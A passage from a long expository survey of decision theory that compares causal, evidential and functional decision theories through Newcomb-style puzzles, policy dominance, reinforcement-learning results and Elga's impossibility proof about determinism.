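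With three or more acts, these reasons can form a cycle, favouring P over Q, Q over R and R over P. The agent then goes through its reasons from the strongest to the weakest and ignores any that would complete a cycle. (Equally strong reasons need a further rule for breaking ties.)

In Newcomb's problem, N favours taking both boxes by $2,000, and in the e-mail case it favours refusing by $200 million, so the hedge does not change the agent's choice in either case. But in the Adversarial Offer, a buyer who takes a box expects that declining would have been 25 cents better, while one who declines expects that taking a box would have been about $1.63 better. Declining is therefore worse news, so the agent buys.

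The theory does better with the Frustrater, a problem invented by Jack Spencer and Ian Wells. The agent may take box A, box B or an envelope that always contains $40. If the predictor expects the agent to take one of the boxes, it puts $100 in the other. In the *Guide*'s version, the predictor puts $40 in each box if it expects the agent to take the envelope, and its predictions are 80% reliable. An agent that takes a box expects that the envelope would have been worth $26 more, but one that takes the envelope expects that a box would have been worth only $2 more. Gallow's agent therefore takes the envelope, whereas CDT always prefers one of the boxes. The seller, by contrast, can exploit Gallow's agent because she fills both boxes generously when she expects no purchase.

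A variation called the Semi-Frustrator shows a drawback of the theory. You point to a white box or a black one and receive what is inside. The predictor has put $100 in the box she thinks you won't point to. Her predictions are always correct for people who point with their left hand but only half the time for people who point with their right, and using your right hand costs a small fee. Gallow's theory recommends using your right hand, even though pointing to the same box with your left would earn slightly more, whatever the boxes contain.

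Gallow thinks this is the correct answer and that the dominance principle is wrong here. People who use their right hand leave with more money on average, but they pay a fee that has no effect on what is in the boxes. Causal decision theorists object when an EDT agent does the same thing.

### Why stable theories break the sure-thing principle

Gallow later proved that every plausible theory of this kind must give up something similar. He calls a theory stable if it ranks the available acts completely and transitively using only the value of each act in each state and the probability of each state given each act. Neither changes as the agent makes up its mind, so the ranking doesn't change either. Unlike CDT, EDT is stable in this sense.

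His theorem is that no stable theory can satisfy all three of these conditions:

- **The sure-thing principle, in a causal form.** Suppose the agent can't influence whether E is true, and two acts are equally good if E is false. Then one is at least as good as the other overall exactly when it is at least as good if E is true.
- **Avoiding hopeless acts.** An act is irrational if, for some fixed amount, it always yields less than that amount and every other act always yields more.
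- **Risk neutrality.** For an agent that does not mind risk, replacing uncertain amounts with their expected values makes no difference to the ranking.

We can follow the proof by comparing two decisions between acts A and B. In both, a perfect predictor puts $100 on whichever act you will not choose.

In the first decision, there is also a 20% chance, whatever you choose, that the predictor plays no part. In that case A pays $100 and B pays nothing, so A is clearly better. When the predictor does play a part, A and B are symmetric, so a stable theory has to rank them equally. By the sure-thing principle, A is better overall.

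In the second decision's special case, both acts pay $50. This case has a probability of 40% if you choose A and zero if you choose B, although your choice doesn't influence it. The acts are equally good in this case and again mirror images otherwise, so by the sure-thing principle they are equally good overall.

But the expected payments in the two decisions are the same:

| | Payment from A | Payment from B |
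|---|---|---|
| Given that you choose A | $20 | $80 |
| Given that you choose B | $100 | $0 |

Risk neutrality requires a stable theory to rank A and B the same way in both decisions. It can't rank A higher and also rank them equally, so no such theory exists.

Gallow thinks the conditions about hopeless acts and risk should be uncontroversial, which leaves a choice between stability and the sure-thing principle. CDT keeps the sure-thing principle and does not have to treat mirror-image acts as equally good, because their values also depend on how confident you are that you will choose A. EDT gives up the principle and ranks A higher in the second decision, because choosing A is evidence for the case in which everything pays $50. Gallow's own theory also ranks A higher in both decisions.

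He proves a similar result for a weaker principle, which lets the agent ignore only cases where two acts have exactly the same outcome. This proof also assumes that removing a hopeless act never makes a rational choice irrational. CDT also violates that assumption. Suppose one door always pays $100, a second always costs $100, and a third pays $101 if a perfect predictor predicted that the agent would choose the second, and nothing otherwise. Under CDT, an agent that is nearly sure it will choose the second door should choose the third, but if we remove the second door, it should choose the first.

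The theorem implies that any answer to Dewey that also demands stability can't include the sure-thing principle in this general form. It doesn't imply that the agent must pay the researcher, since EDT and Gallow's theory both violate the principle but only the EDT agent pays.

### Playing safe

Solomon thinks causal decision theorists can explain the appeal of the envelope in the Frustrater without a new theory of causes or news. The envelope is the safe option, and people who prefer it may simply dislike risk. He uses Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility, which starts from an act's worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the probability of getting at least that much. If r(p) = p², uncertain improvements count for less than in ordinary expected utility.

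In Spencer and Wells's version of the Frustrater, each box holds $50 if the predictor foresaw the envelope. Suppose the agent gives that prediction a probability of 0.5 and gives each box 0.25. Either box then pays at least $50 with probability 0.75 and $100 with probability 0.25. Ordinary CDT values it at $50, but the risk-weighted value is

0.75² × 50 + 0.25² × 50 = 31.25

so the agent takes the $40. If it keeps deliberating, and the predictor is right 90% of the time, it ends up about 85% sure that it will take the envelope.

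This also helps with a two-stage case from Spencer, in which the agent can take $35 or enter a room where it will face the Frustrater. An ordinary CDT agent takes the $35 because it expects to choose badly in the room, even though the envelope would guarantee $40. An agent that expects to take the envelope enters the room. Solomon does not insist that disliking risk is rational. Causal decision theorists who think disliking risk is irrational can dismiss the intuition about the envelope, but they then need another answer to the two-stage case.

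The Adversarial Offer is harder to escape this way. With the same r, a box that contains money with probability q has a net value of −1 + 3q² dollars. If the buyer thinks each box is equally likely to be full or empty, this is −25 cents, and he declines. But as he becomes sure that he will decline, q rises to 0.875 and a box seems worth about $1.30 more than it costs. If he deliberates until his beliefs settle, he ends up about 95% sure that he will buy one. Only an extreme dislike of risk would make declining stable.

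Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest a different cautious rule. The buyer could consider several sets of probabilities, including one on which box 1 is probably empty and one on which box 2 is, and judge each act by the set that is worst for it. He then buys nothing. He also takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem and refuses to pay the researcher, because the rule respects dominance when the states are causally independent of the acts. However, he gives up the principle that a rational agent should always accept at least one of two complementary bets, which follows from having a single set of probabilities.

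### What reinforcement learners settle on

A reinforcement learner is a program that learns by trial and error which actions bring rewards. Its learning method can favour a particular decision theory even if nobody gives it one. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies learners whose rewards depend on their policy as well as on the action they take. For example, other drivers may cut in front of a self-driving car more often if they know it always gives way.

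Bell and colleagues considered learners that estimate the value of each action and increasingly choose the one with the highest estimate. They proved that if such a learner settles on a policy and its estimates become accurate, the policy must be ratifiable. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box is worth 5 and the opaque box is worth 10 if the predictor fills it, which happens with the same probability that the learner takes only the opaque box. Under any fixed policy, taking both boxes earns 5 more than taking one, so the learner can settle only on taking both. It then earns 5, though always taking one box would earn 10.

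Some learners never settle on a policy. In Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time, which is also the best policy. A learner that nearly always takes the action with the highest estimate can't do this, so it keeps switching between cities. Bell and colleagues constructed another problem in which even learners that can mix their actions more evenly fail to settle.

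These results are about simple learners and don't predict what a modern language model will choose. A follow-up paper, *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026), tests an agent that judges whole policies by their worst-case value, much like Oesterheld and Conitzer's cautious buyer.

This caution makes the agent perform worse when most environments are safe. In one experiment, the more rewarding of two actions carried a small risk of disaster in some environments. When 99% of the environments had this risk, the cautious agent's median loss compared with the best policy was 9.6, against about 610 for an ordinary agent that wrongly expected safety. When 99% were safe, the cautious agent's median loss was 39.6, against 0.4 for an ordinary agent with accurate expectations.

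In Newcomb's problem, with $1 in the transparent box and up to $10 in the opaque one, the new agent takes only the opaque box whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 0.55. It does this because it compares whole policies, and the predictor responds to the policy. Neither learning nor caution about uncertainty affects the choice, because Aryal and colleagues gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance.

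## Axioms for whole policies instead of single acts

The agent that Aryal and colleagues tested takes one box because it compares whole policies instead of single acts. A policy is a rule that fixes what an agent does for every observation it might make, such as "if the researcher writes, refuse to pay". Once the e-mail has arrived, the trading agent's choice has the same structure as Newcomb's problem, but a policy of taking one box gets the box filled, while the trading agent's policy affects only in which cases the researcher writes. Axioms about policies might therefore answer the one-box version of Dewey's question, which asks for an agent that refuses to pay and still takes one box.

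### What each theory holds fixed

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) explains FDT by comparing an agent and its predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If both compute 6288 + 1048, both will show 7336, although neither influences the other. Likewise, if a predictor has an accurate model of the agent, its prediction and the agent's choice depend on the same mathematical function. When an FDT agent considers a different output of that function, it therefore lets the contents of Newcomb's box change but holds fixed a scandal or a lesion, which do not depend on it.

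To show that this distinction matters, they imagine offering a CDT agent two binding commitments. The agent would commit to taking one box before the predictor examined it, because the predictor would then put the million in the box. It would refuse to commit to not smoking in the smoking lesion problem, because the commitment would not remove the lesion. A commitment to pay the researcher is like the commitment not to smoke, since it would not prevent a scandal.

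Meacham (2010) introduced cohesive decision theory in *Binding and Its Consequences*. He defines a comprehensive strategy as a function that selects an available act for every decision problem an agent could face. An agent that follows the theory acts on the strategy it would have wanted to bind itself to at the start of its life. The theory has evidential and causal versions, which differ in how the agent calculates a strategy's expected utility.

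Updateless choice is a broader idea in which an agent ranks its policies by the beliefs it had before it observed anything. Its observations determine which part of the best policy it carries out, but do not change the ranking. This approach specifies when the agent should judge a policy, but not which facts vary with the policy, so it needs another theory to identify them.

| Theory | What the agent compares | What it holds fixed |
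|---|---|---|
| FDT | outputs of its decision procedure | whatever does not depend on the output, causally or logically |
| Cohesive, causal version | strategies it could have bound itself to at the start of its life | whatever it could not have influenced at that time |
| Cohesive, evidential version | the same strategies | only facts about which its strategy is no evidence |
| Updateless choice | policies, judged by its earliest beliefs | whatever the theory it borrows from holds fixed |

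Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of FDT that chooses whole policies, though their paper mostly discusses single outputs.

### Policy dominance

The dominance principle for acts makes an agent take both boxes. We can adapt it to policies as follows:

**Policy dominance** compares policies only in states whose probabilities do not depend on which policy is chosen. It rules out a policy if another available policy does at least as well in every such state, and better in at least one that has positive probability.

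In the trading agent's case, the policies are to pay if asked and to refuse if asked. The states record whether there is a scandal and whether the researcher predicts the agent correctly. The results, in millions of dollars, are:

| | Pay if asked | Refuse if asked |
|---|---|---|
| Scandal, researcher right | no e-mail, −150 | e-mail, −150 |
| Scandal, researcher wrong | e-mail, −250 | no e-mail, −150 |
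| No scandal, researcher right | e-mail, −100 | no e-mail, 0 |
| No scandal, researcher wrong | no e-mail, 0 | e-mail, 0 |

Refusing is never worse and is sometimes better, so policy dominance rejects paying however accurate the researcher is. (If the researcher reads payers and refusers with different accuracy, we can use finer states that record what the researcher would predict about each. The result is the same.)

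In Newcomb's problem, the states can be whether the prediction is right or wrong. They cannot be the contents of the box, because the million is much more likely to be there under a policy of taking one box than under a policy of taking both. Neither policy dominates when the states are a right and a wrong prediction. If the predictor is perfect, only the state with a right prediction remains, so policy dominance requires the agent to take one box.

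Policy dominance also rejects the other sure losses in the earlier examples. In Torture, a policy of paying on red never changes the coin and sometimes costs a dollar. Beauty loses 2 by accepting all of Conitzer's bets and nothing by declining them. In the Adversarial Offer, paying 20 cents on Monday to cancel Tuesday's sale, which the causal axioms allowed, is worse than declining both offers.

The principle needs a restriction when there are infinitely many policies. Meacham discusses a case in which Satan offers Eve half an apple, then a quarter, then an eighth, and so on forever. Each piece is worth its size to her, but if she accepts infinitely many she loses 10 by being expelled from Eden. Under both CDT and EDT, she should accept every piece, because each one makes her better off whatever she does about the others, so she ends up with −9. Policy dominance rules out this policy, but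 it also rules out all the others, because accepting finitely many pieces is worse than accepting one more, and accepting infinitely many is worse than accepting none. Where no option is best, Meacham permits any option whose value is close enough to the upper limit, and policy dominance would need a similar exception.

In *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), an exchange published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an anonymous correspondent raises a different doubt, suggesting that refusing is the best strategy at the start but paying is best once the termite letter has come. Nate Soares replies that there are four conceivable situations, depending on whether the letter arrives and whether there are termites. If the owner refuses, the letter arrives only when there are termites, and if she pays, it arrives only when there are none. She can choose between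 these two patterns, but she can't change how likely termites are, so a payer is "basically just burning $1000".

Soares wants the owner to reason this way without treating the letter's arrival as settled, because she might be in a scenario that the predictor is only imagining, where refusing would stop the letter from being sent. Refusing doesn't require this assumption, since a CDT agent treats the letter's arrival as settled and still refuses.

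### When a common cause shapes the policy

Policy dominance depends on knowing which states are independent of the policy, and an evidential reading of "independent" brings back the original problem. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version of the smoking lesion, smoking is worth $1,000 and avoiding cancer is worth $1,000,000. People with the lesion get cancer 99% of the time, and people without it 1% of the time. Suppose also that half the population has the lesion and that it influences smoking by shaping people's policies, so that 90% of people with the lesion have a policy of smoking, compared with 10% of people without it.

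A policy of smoking is then strong evidence of the lesion. The probability of avoiding cancer is 0.108 given that policy and 0.892 given a policy of not smoking, so the expected values are:

Smoke: 0.108 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 = $109,000

Do not smoke: 0.892 × 1,000,000 = $892,000

An agent that conditions on its policy gives up smoking, though this has no effect on whether it has the lesion. Judging policies before observing anything doesn't prevent this, because the policy is itself evidence about the lesion. A clinic could charge this agent hundreds of thousands of dollars for a binding pledge not to smoke, provided that people who take the pledge rarely have the lesion. On a causal reading, or under FDT, the lesion is independent of the policy, so not smoking loses $1,000 in every state and policy dominance rules it out.

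The trading agent avoids this trap only because nothing in Fallenstein's story links its policy to scandals before the e-mail arrives. An evidential policy rule protects it from the researcher, but not from someone who finds such a link.

The causal reading has its own difficulty, because its recommendation depends on how far back we place the choice of policy, and CDT has no rule for where to place it. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) illustrates this with a predictor who examines the agent's genes at birth. No commitment the agent makes after birth can affect the prediction, so the causal reading recommends taking two boxes. If we imagine the agent choosing its genes before birth, the same reading recommends taking one.

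For FDT, the difficulty is deciding what counts as a prediction of the procedure's output. If the predictor uses the genes to work out how the agent will reason, the prediction depends on the output. If she knows only that carriers of a certain gene usually take one box, the gene is more like a lesion, and an FDT agent should presumably take both boxes. Many predictors would fall between these cases, such as one that fits a statistical model to people's past choices. Yudkowsky and Soares write that an imperfect model weakens the dependence without removing it, but this doesn't settle when a statistical pattern becomes a model of the agent's reasoning.

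### Supposing that a procedure had a different output

Even when the predictor runs an exact simulation, an FDT agent has to suppose something logically impossible. If a deterministic procedure outputs "refuse" for a given input, it can no more output "pay" for that input than 6288 + 1048 can equal 7337. Philosophers call such a supposition a counterpossible. Yudkowsky and Soares consider the lack of a satisfactory theory of counterpossibles FDT's main drawback compared with CDT.

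In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein consider having the agent suppose instead that it used some other procedure. But the predictor in Newcomb's problem predicts the procedure the agent actually uses, so the agent would also have to imagine the predictor treating that procedure as if it behaved like the other one, which raises the same problem. They are not discouraged, because mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably contradictory. They discuss one approach based on graphical models and another based on searching for proofs.

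In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz points out that in mathematics anything follows from a falsehood. If FDT recommends taking one box, then on the supposition that it recommends taking both, we can prove that the opaque box is empty and also that it contains a million dollars. He adds that we don't know which of the procedure's other outputs to hold fixed. If supposing a new answer to one problem also changed the answers to others, an agent might choose an act in one problem because of the advantages of a different act in another.

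The blog post *Contaminated Worlds Theory* answers the first point by having the agent discard every supposition that implies every statement. Only the act that FDT recommends would then remain. But an agent still working out what FDT recommends needs to compare that act with the alternatives, which this method discards.

Schwarz suggests a simpler supposition, "I am the kind of agent who chooses A". This removes the contradiction, since such agents could exist, and it resembles Meacham's choice between strategies. But we still need to know what else would be different about that kind of agent, including whether it would have a lesion.

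### Is there a representation theorem?

FDT has no representation theorem of its own. Yudkowsky and Soares use Joyce's, and in their view EDT, CDT and FDT differ only in the kind of supposition they supply to the theorem.

Schwarz doubts that the theorem applies. Joyce assumes that when an agent supposes an act, its probabilities remain coherent and the act is certain to occur. The first assumption is doubtful if the supposition contradicts arithmetic. The second fails in ordinary blackmail, where a blackmailer threatens only people she expects to pay. If we suppose that FDT recommends refusing, she probably makes no threat, so the agent never gets to refuse. The second problem is easier to repair, because the policy "refuse if threatened" can be true of an agent whom nobody threatens.

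We can easily get part of a theorem for policies by replacing Savage's acts with policies and using states that do not depend on the policy, such as whether there is a scandal and whether the prediction is accurate. An agent whose ranking of policies satisfies Savage's axioms then maximises expected utility over policies. If the predictor is reliable, this agent takes one box and refuses to pay the researcher.

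Two axioms are still missing. One has to say which states qualify:

P(K, supposing policy π) = P(K) for every K that does not depend on π

This is the condition CDT needs, with a policy in place of an act. For FDT, "depend" must also cover logical dependence, and nobody has shown how to derive that from preferences. The other missing axiom must require the agent to carry out the policy it ranked highest at the start, whatever it has learned since.

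### Paying when it can no longer help

A thought experiment called counterfactual mugging illustrates a drawback of the second axiom. A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid on tails. The agent knows all this and sees that the coin has landed tails.

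An agent that chooses by its present beliefs keeps its money, whether it follows CDT or EDT. An updateless agent pays, even though it knows that the coin has landed and that it will get nothing in return, because before the toss a policy of paying was worth (10,000 − 100)/2 = $4,950.

Policy dominance doesn't require this payment, because refusing is better on tails. An agent pays if it chooses the policy with the highest expected utility and then keeps to it. Paying doesn't violate Savage's sure-thing principle, since the two policies have different outcomes on heads as well as on tails. But the agent has to give up the natural idea that, once it knows the coin has landed tails, the money it would have received on heads no longer matters. Someone unwilling to give up that idea can accept policy dominance and still refuse to pay the mugger.

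Other cases make the same sort of payment look more reasonable. In Parfit's hitchhiker, an agent is dying in the desert, and a driver offers a lift if the agent will pay $1,000 on reaching the city. The driver can't enforce the promise but detects lies with 99% accuracy. Dying is as bad as losing $1,000,000. Once in the city, CDT and EDT agents have no reason to pay. They can foresee this, so they can't sincerely promise to pay, and the driver usually leaves them behind. The expected losses are:

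Pay in the city: 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = $10,990

Do not pay: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = $990,000

With a perfect lie detector, policy dominance alone requires the agent to pay. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that this case has the same structure as a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, where the predictor fills the second box only if the agent would leave the $1,000 in the first box after seeing the second one full. Many people would pay the driver but take both transparent boxes, and they suspect that vivid details or a sense of obligation to the driver explain the difference. They add that an FDT agent has no reason to pay to avoid information, unlike the EDT agent in Optional Newcomb.

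### Schwarz's examples against FDT

Schwarz thinks it would be insane to follow FDT in some cases. In one, you can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, and you are certain that nothing similar will ever happen again. An FDT agent refuses, because people who refuse are less likely to be blackmailed. Schwarz answers that you are already being blackmailed, so avoiding blackmail is no longer an option.

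His example needs a remarkably accurate blackmailer. Suppose she misreads people at rate ε, whichever policy they have, and that ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000. The average cost is (1 − ε) × $1 for a policy of paying and ε × $1,000,000 for a policy of refusing. Refusing is better only if she misreads fewer than about one person in a million, so an FDT agent also pays a less accurate blackmailer. The objection still stands for larger demands, since at any error rate below one half, refusing is the better policy if the demand is large enough.

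Schwarz's other example, Procreation, doesn't involve a threat. A man knows that having children would make him miserable. He has reason to believe his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, he would probably never have been born, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. An FDT agent therefore has children and is miserable, even though he already knows that he exists. The causal version of cohesive decision theory avoids this result if we evaluate strategies from the start of the man's life, because by then his father has already made the choice.

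A commenter under Schwarz's post objects that the cases where FDT does worse are either impossible or, if the predictions are fallible, less likely than those where it does better. Procreation would also need an endless series of ancestors if every father reasoned the same way and existed only because his own father had children. Schwarz replies that he always meant the predictions to be fallible. He accepts that selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population, but he doesn't see even a statistical advantage in Procreation. Another argument for FDT, from the forum LessWrong, is that an outcome can depend on what an agent would do in a situation that never arises. This is true of blackmail, but it doesn't explain why someone who knows the situation has arisen should act as if it might not have.

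Schwarz would rather change what agents care about. A CDT agent that hates giving in to threats will refuse to pay a blackmailer, and twins who care about each other will cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Such motives don't make a CDT agent take one box in Newcomb's problem. Schwarz accepts this because he thinks taking both boxes is right and that such problems almost never occur.

### An agent that might be the prediction

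Another approach keeps CDT and uses the earlier idea that the agent may be a simulation whose choice decides whether the predictor fills the box. If the agent gives this a probability of 0.5, CDT favours taking only one box by 0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 = $499,500.

Cooper and colleagues ask how far this idea extends. An agent facing a predictor that is right 75% of the time can imagine that the predictor tosses a coin, simulates the agent on tails, and fills the box at random on heads. This has the structure of the Sleeping Beauty problem. A halfer assigns probability 1/4 to being the simulation, and a thirder assigns 1/3. Either probability is high enough for CDT to recommend taking one box.

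In their general model, parts of the world depend on the agent's policy through a function F. If the agent takes an act with probability p, the part in question takes it with probability F(p). They use a ratifiable form of CDT, in which each act that a policy uses must look best to an agent that expects to follow that policy. Whether CDT then permits the policy that is best from the initial standpoint depends on F:

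| Form of F | Result |
|---|---|
| A function of a fixed number of simulated choices | CDT permits the best policy |
| Differentiable | CDT permits the best policy, but the simulations the agent imagines may vary with its policy |
| Continuous | Increasingly accurate simulation models lead CDT towards a best policy |
| With sudden jumps | In some problems, no reasonable beliefs about location make CDT permit the best policy |

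A jump occurs, for example, when a predictor fills the box only if the agent's probability of taking one box is at least a half. In the last row, "reasonable" means that the agent gives some probability to being each exact copy of itself that might exist, and none to being in a situation that cannot arise.

Permitting the best policy is not the same as requiring it. In one of their examples, Dorothea plays a Prisoner's Dilemma against her twin Theodora, who wakes twice without remembering the first time and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates on both occasions. Dorothea gets 3 if both twins cooperate, 5 if only Theodora does, 0 if only Dorothea does, and 2 if neither does. Each time Theodora wakes, it is as if she simulated Dorothea three times, then followed the majority with probability 5/6 and did the opposite otherwise. That makes six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so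 Dorothea gives probability 6/7 to being simulated. CDT then permits three policies:

| Probability that Dorothea cooperates | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 |
| about 0.36 | 1.68 |
| about 0.88 | 2.19 |

The last policy is the best of all and the middle one is the worst, but CDT permits both because it checks only whether a small change of policy would be an improvement. An axiom based on this approach would need another rule for choosing among the permitted policies.

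The approach also inherits the problem of common causes. Cooper and colleagues define the best policy evidentially, by conditioning on the policy, and do not specify how the dependence arises. A lesion whose presence varied with people's policies would therefore fit their definitions as well as a predictor does. To justify not smoking, the agent would have to assign some probability to being its own lesion.

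### Policies in a learning agent

Aryal and colleagues built policy choice directly into their infra-Bayesian agent. The agent represents its beliefs as a set of evaluators, each containing a probability distribution and a fixed amount called an offset. A policy's worst-case value is its lowest value under any evaluator. When an observation rules out some possible histories, the agent adds the value it expected from them to the offset, whereas an ordinary Bayesian agent would discard it. This is meant to keep the agent's later ranking of plans consistent with its earlier one, as the second missing axiom would.

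In their Newcomb's problem, the agent chooses a probability p of taking one box, and a predictor with accuracy α predicts one box with probability p × (2α − 1) + 1 − α. With $1 and up to $10 in the boxes, the expected payoff is

(1 − p) × 1 + 10 × [p × (2α − 1) + 1 − α]

At a predictor accuracy of 0.9, always taking one box earns $9 on average and always taking both earns $2. At 0.55, every policy earns $5.50 on average, so the agent switches policies at that accuracy. Over 1,000 simulated episodes, the agent consistently chose the best policy, and the same method found the best policies in Death in Damascus and in a coordination game.

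The Newcomb experiment doesn't test the offset, because the agent knows the whole set-up in advance, including the formula that links the prediction to its policy, and so never revises its beliefs. If the researchers had instead given the agent a formula linking a lesion to its policy, it would have stopped smoking.

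## What the impossibility theorems rule out

Axioms for policies and for CDT both need a clause specifying which facts the agent should hold fixed. CDT's clause is that supposing an act does not change the probability of anything the act can't influence. Elga (2021) proves in *Confession of a causal decision theorist* that some agents cannot obey this clause, even when nobody is trying to predict them. If the laws of nature are deterministic, an agent could act differently only if the past or the laws were different, so the agent can't hold both fixed.

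### Bets on physics

Elga's proof covers all suppositional theories. A suppositional theory says that the value of an act A is

U(A) = the expected value of the outcome under P_A

where P_A is the agent's probability function after it supposes A. The theory may use any kind of supposition that gives coherent probabilities and makes A certain. EDT qualifies because it uses probabilities conditional on A. The standard versions of CDT qualify too, and so would FDT if somebody found a coherent way to suppose that a procedure had a different output.

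The proof compares two decisions, both adapted from Arif Ahmed. In Betting on the Laws, you think a deterministic theory D, such as Newtonian mechanics, is more likely to be true than false. You endorse D by raising your hand or deny it by keeping your hand down. You care only about being right, which is worth 1, and being wrong is worth 0. You are certain that your choice influences neither D nor the distant past.

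In Newcomb on the Past, you have the same options and the same beliefs, but you want something else. Let H be the proposition that the state of the world at the start of 1900, combined with D, entails that you raise your hand now. You would love H to be true, which is worth M to you, and you slightly prefer to keep your hand down, which is worth T:

| | H is true | H is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise your hand | M | 0 |
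| Keep it down | M + T | T |

If M is a million and T is a thousand, this is the payoff table from Newcomb's problem, with the state of the world in 1900 in place of the predictor.

Elga shows that at least one of these claims is false:

- **Bet:** Betting on the Laws is possible, and you should always endorse D in it.
- **Two-box:** Newcomb on the Past is possible, and you should always keep your hand down in it.
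- **Suppositional:** Some suppositional theory, perhaps one that nobody has thought of yet, gives the right verdict in every case of both kinds.

If D is true and you raise your hand, H must be true. If D is true and you keep your hand down, H must be false. This excludes two combinations, so a suppositional theory has to assign probabilities of this form:

| | H and D | H, not D | Neither | D, not H |
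|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supposing you raise your hand | a | b | c | 0 |
| Supposing you keep it down | 0 | d | f | e |

1. Endorsing D is right with probability a, and denying it is right with probability d + f. Bet therefore requires d + f < a.
2. H has probability a + b if you raise your hand and d if you don't. If raising your hand made H even slightly more probable, a large enough M would make it the better act. Two-box therefore requires a + b ≤ d.
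3. Putting these together gives a ≤ a + b ≤ d ≤ d + f < a. But a can't be less than itself.

Suppose an EDT agent gives D a probability of 0.9 whichever act it performs. It endorses D, as Bet requires. But it also thinks H is at least 90% likely if it raises its hand and at most 10% likely if it doesn't, so it raises its hand for the million and violates Two-box.

A CDT agent that holds the past fixed gives H the same probability under both suppositions, say 0.5. If it supposes that it keeps its hand down, H can be true only if D is false, so denying D has at least a 0.5 probability of being right. If it supposes that it raises its hand, D can be true only if H is, so endorsing D has at most a 0.5 probability of being right. The agent therefore has no reason to endorse D, even though it is 90% confident in D.

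Elga also proves that if D is more likely than not, no kind of supposition can leave the probabilities of both H and D unchanged. If H is unchanged, P(H) = a + b = d, and if D is unchanged, P(D) = a = e. Since d + e + f = 1, this gives 2a + b + f = 1, so P(D) is at most 1/2.

This is a problem for the two-box version of Dewey's question, because CDT needs a clause that an agent can't satisfy if it is fairly confident in a deterministic theory and believes that its hand influences neither the theory nor the past. Such an agent can still hold the probability of a scandal fixed, so a narrower clause would protect its money. But that clause has to specify which facts beyond the agent's influence it covers.

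People who think one-boxing is right never accepted the clause and have no reason to accept Two-box. An FDT agent would presumably raise its hand in Newcomb on the Past, because what the past entails about its act depends on its procedure's output.

### A sure loss without a predictor

Another of Ahmed's examples, which Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, discusses in detail, shows that holding the past fixed can cost money. You are certain that determinism is true, and you must either raise your arm or not. Let P be the proposition that yesterday's state of the universe, combined with the actual laws of nature, makes it impossible for you to raise your arm. Your payoffs are:

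| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise your arm | $10 | −$1 |
| Don't raise it | $1 | −$10 |

You lose $1 if you raise your arm, because P is then false, and win $1 if you don't, because P is then true. But P is about yesterday, so a CDT agent that holds the past fixed gives it the same probability, p, whichever act it considers. It therefore values raising its arm at 11p − 1 dollars and not raising it at 11p − 10 dollars, so it raises its arm and loses $1.

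The person offering this bet doesn't need to predict anything, and can settle it by looking at the agent's arm. The agent only has to believe in determinism. Kment agrees with Ahmed that the agent should leave their arm down.

A causal decision theorist could instead hold the laws fixed and let the past vary slightly with the act. Kment answers with a bet about the laws that has the same payoffs. P is now the proposition that the laws, combined with the universe's actual state yesterday, rule out raising your arm. An agent that holds the laws fixed gives P the same probability for both acts, so it raises its arm and again loses a dollar.

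### Ways out of Elga's result

Elga lists several ways to avoid the contradiction. One is to reject Bet by claiming that, if determinism is true, your choice does influence the laws. Adam Bales has some sympathy for this idea if laws of nature are only summaries of what happens. In Christopher Hitchcock's version, the laws depend on your choice but aren't caused by it. Either way, you may have to accept that someone who cares only about the truth and thinks a theory is probably true isn't always required to say so. Bet seems obvious even to people who have no view about decision theory.

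Another option is to reject Two-box, as evidentialists do. A causal argument for doing so, inspired by Cian Dorr and Barry Loewer, holds the laws fixed and lets the past depend on the act. Elga notes that statistical mechanics independently supports this view of what would have happened. Its defenders can also say that few people care what the state of the world in 1900 entails, so our intuitions about the case may be unreliable. But they still need an answer to Kment's bet about the laws.

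Some philosophers deny that cases like Newcomb on the Past and Betting on the Laws are proper decisions. James Joyce argues that the usual dominance argument does not apply to the first, and Timothy Williamson and Alexander Sandgren argue similarly about the second. They reject the available sets of dependency hypotheses because each set contains a hypothesis that depends on the act. Elga's second result suggests that a wider search would not find a better set. However, you can still raise your hand or keep it down in these cases, so a theory that excludes them leaves you without advice. Elga's result could equally be a reason to give up suppositional theories.

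Wedgwood's benchmark theory is not suppositional, and it is consistent with both Bet and Two-box. Elga thinks the most serious challenge to it is a proposed counterexample in Bassett's *A critique of benchmark theory* (2015). Other proposals let the agent reason about impossible worlds, or use one kind of supposition for bets on the laws and another for bets on the past. The second idea needs a rule for choosing the kind of supposition, and it isn't clear how that rule should apply to a decision that combines both bets.

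Elga, a causal decision theorist himself, doesn't choose between these options. In *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, Fusco defends CDT against the proof. She treats the laws as predictors and uses the fact that CDT's advice can change as the agent becomes surer of what it will do. This lets her avoid one of the proof's key assumptions, but such changes in advice also make CDT unstable in the Adversarial Offer.

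In Kment's own solution, you evaluate each act on the assumption that it is compatible with all the facts that your decision does not affect. This means following EDT if you are sure that those facts determine what you will do, following CDT if you are sure that they don't, and taking a weighted average of the two if you are unsure. Kment has to reject the usual dominance principle, though he offers a restricted version.

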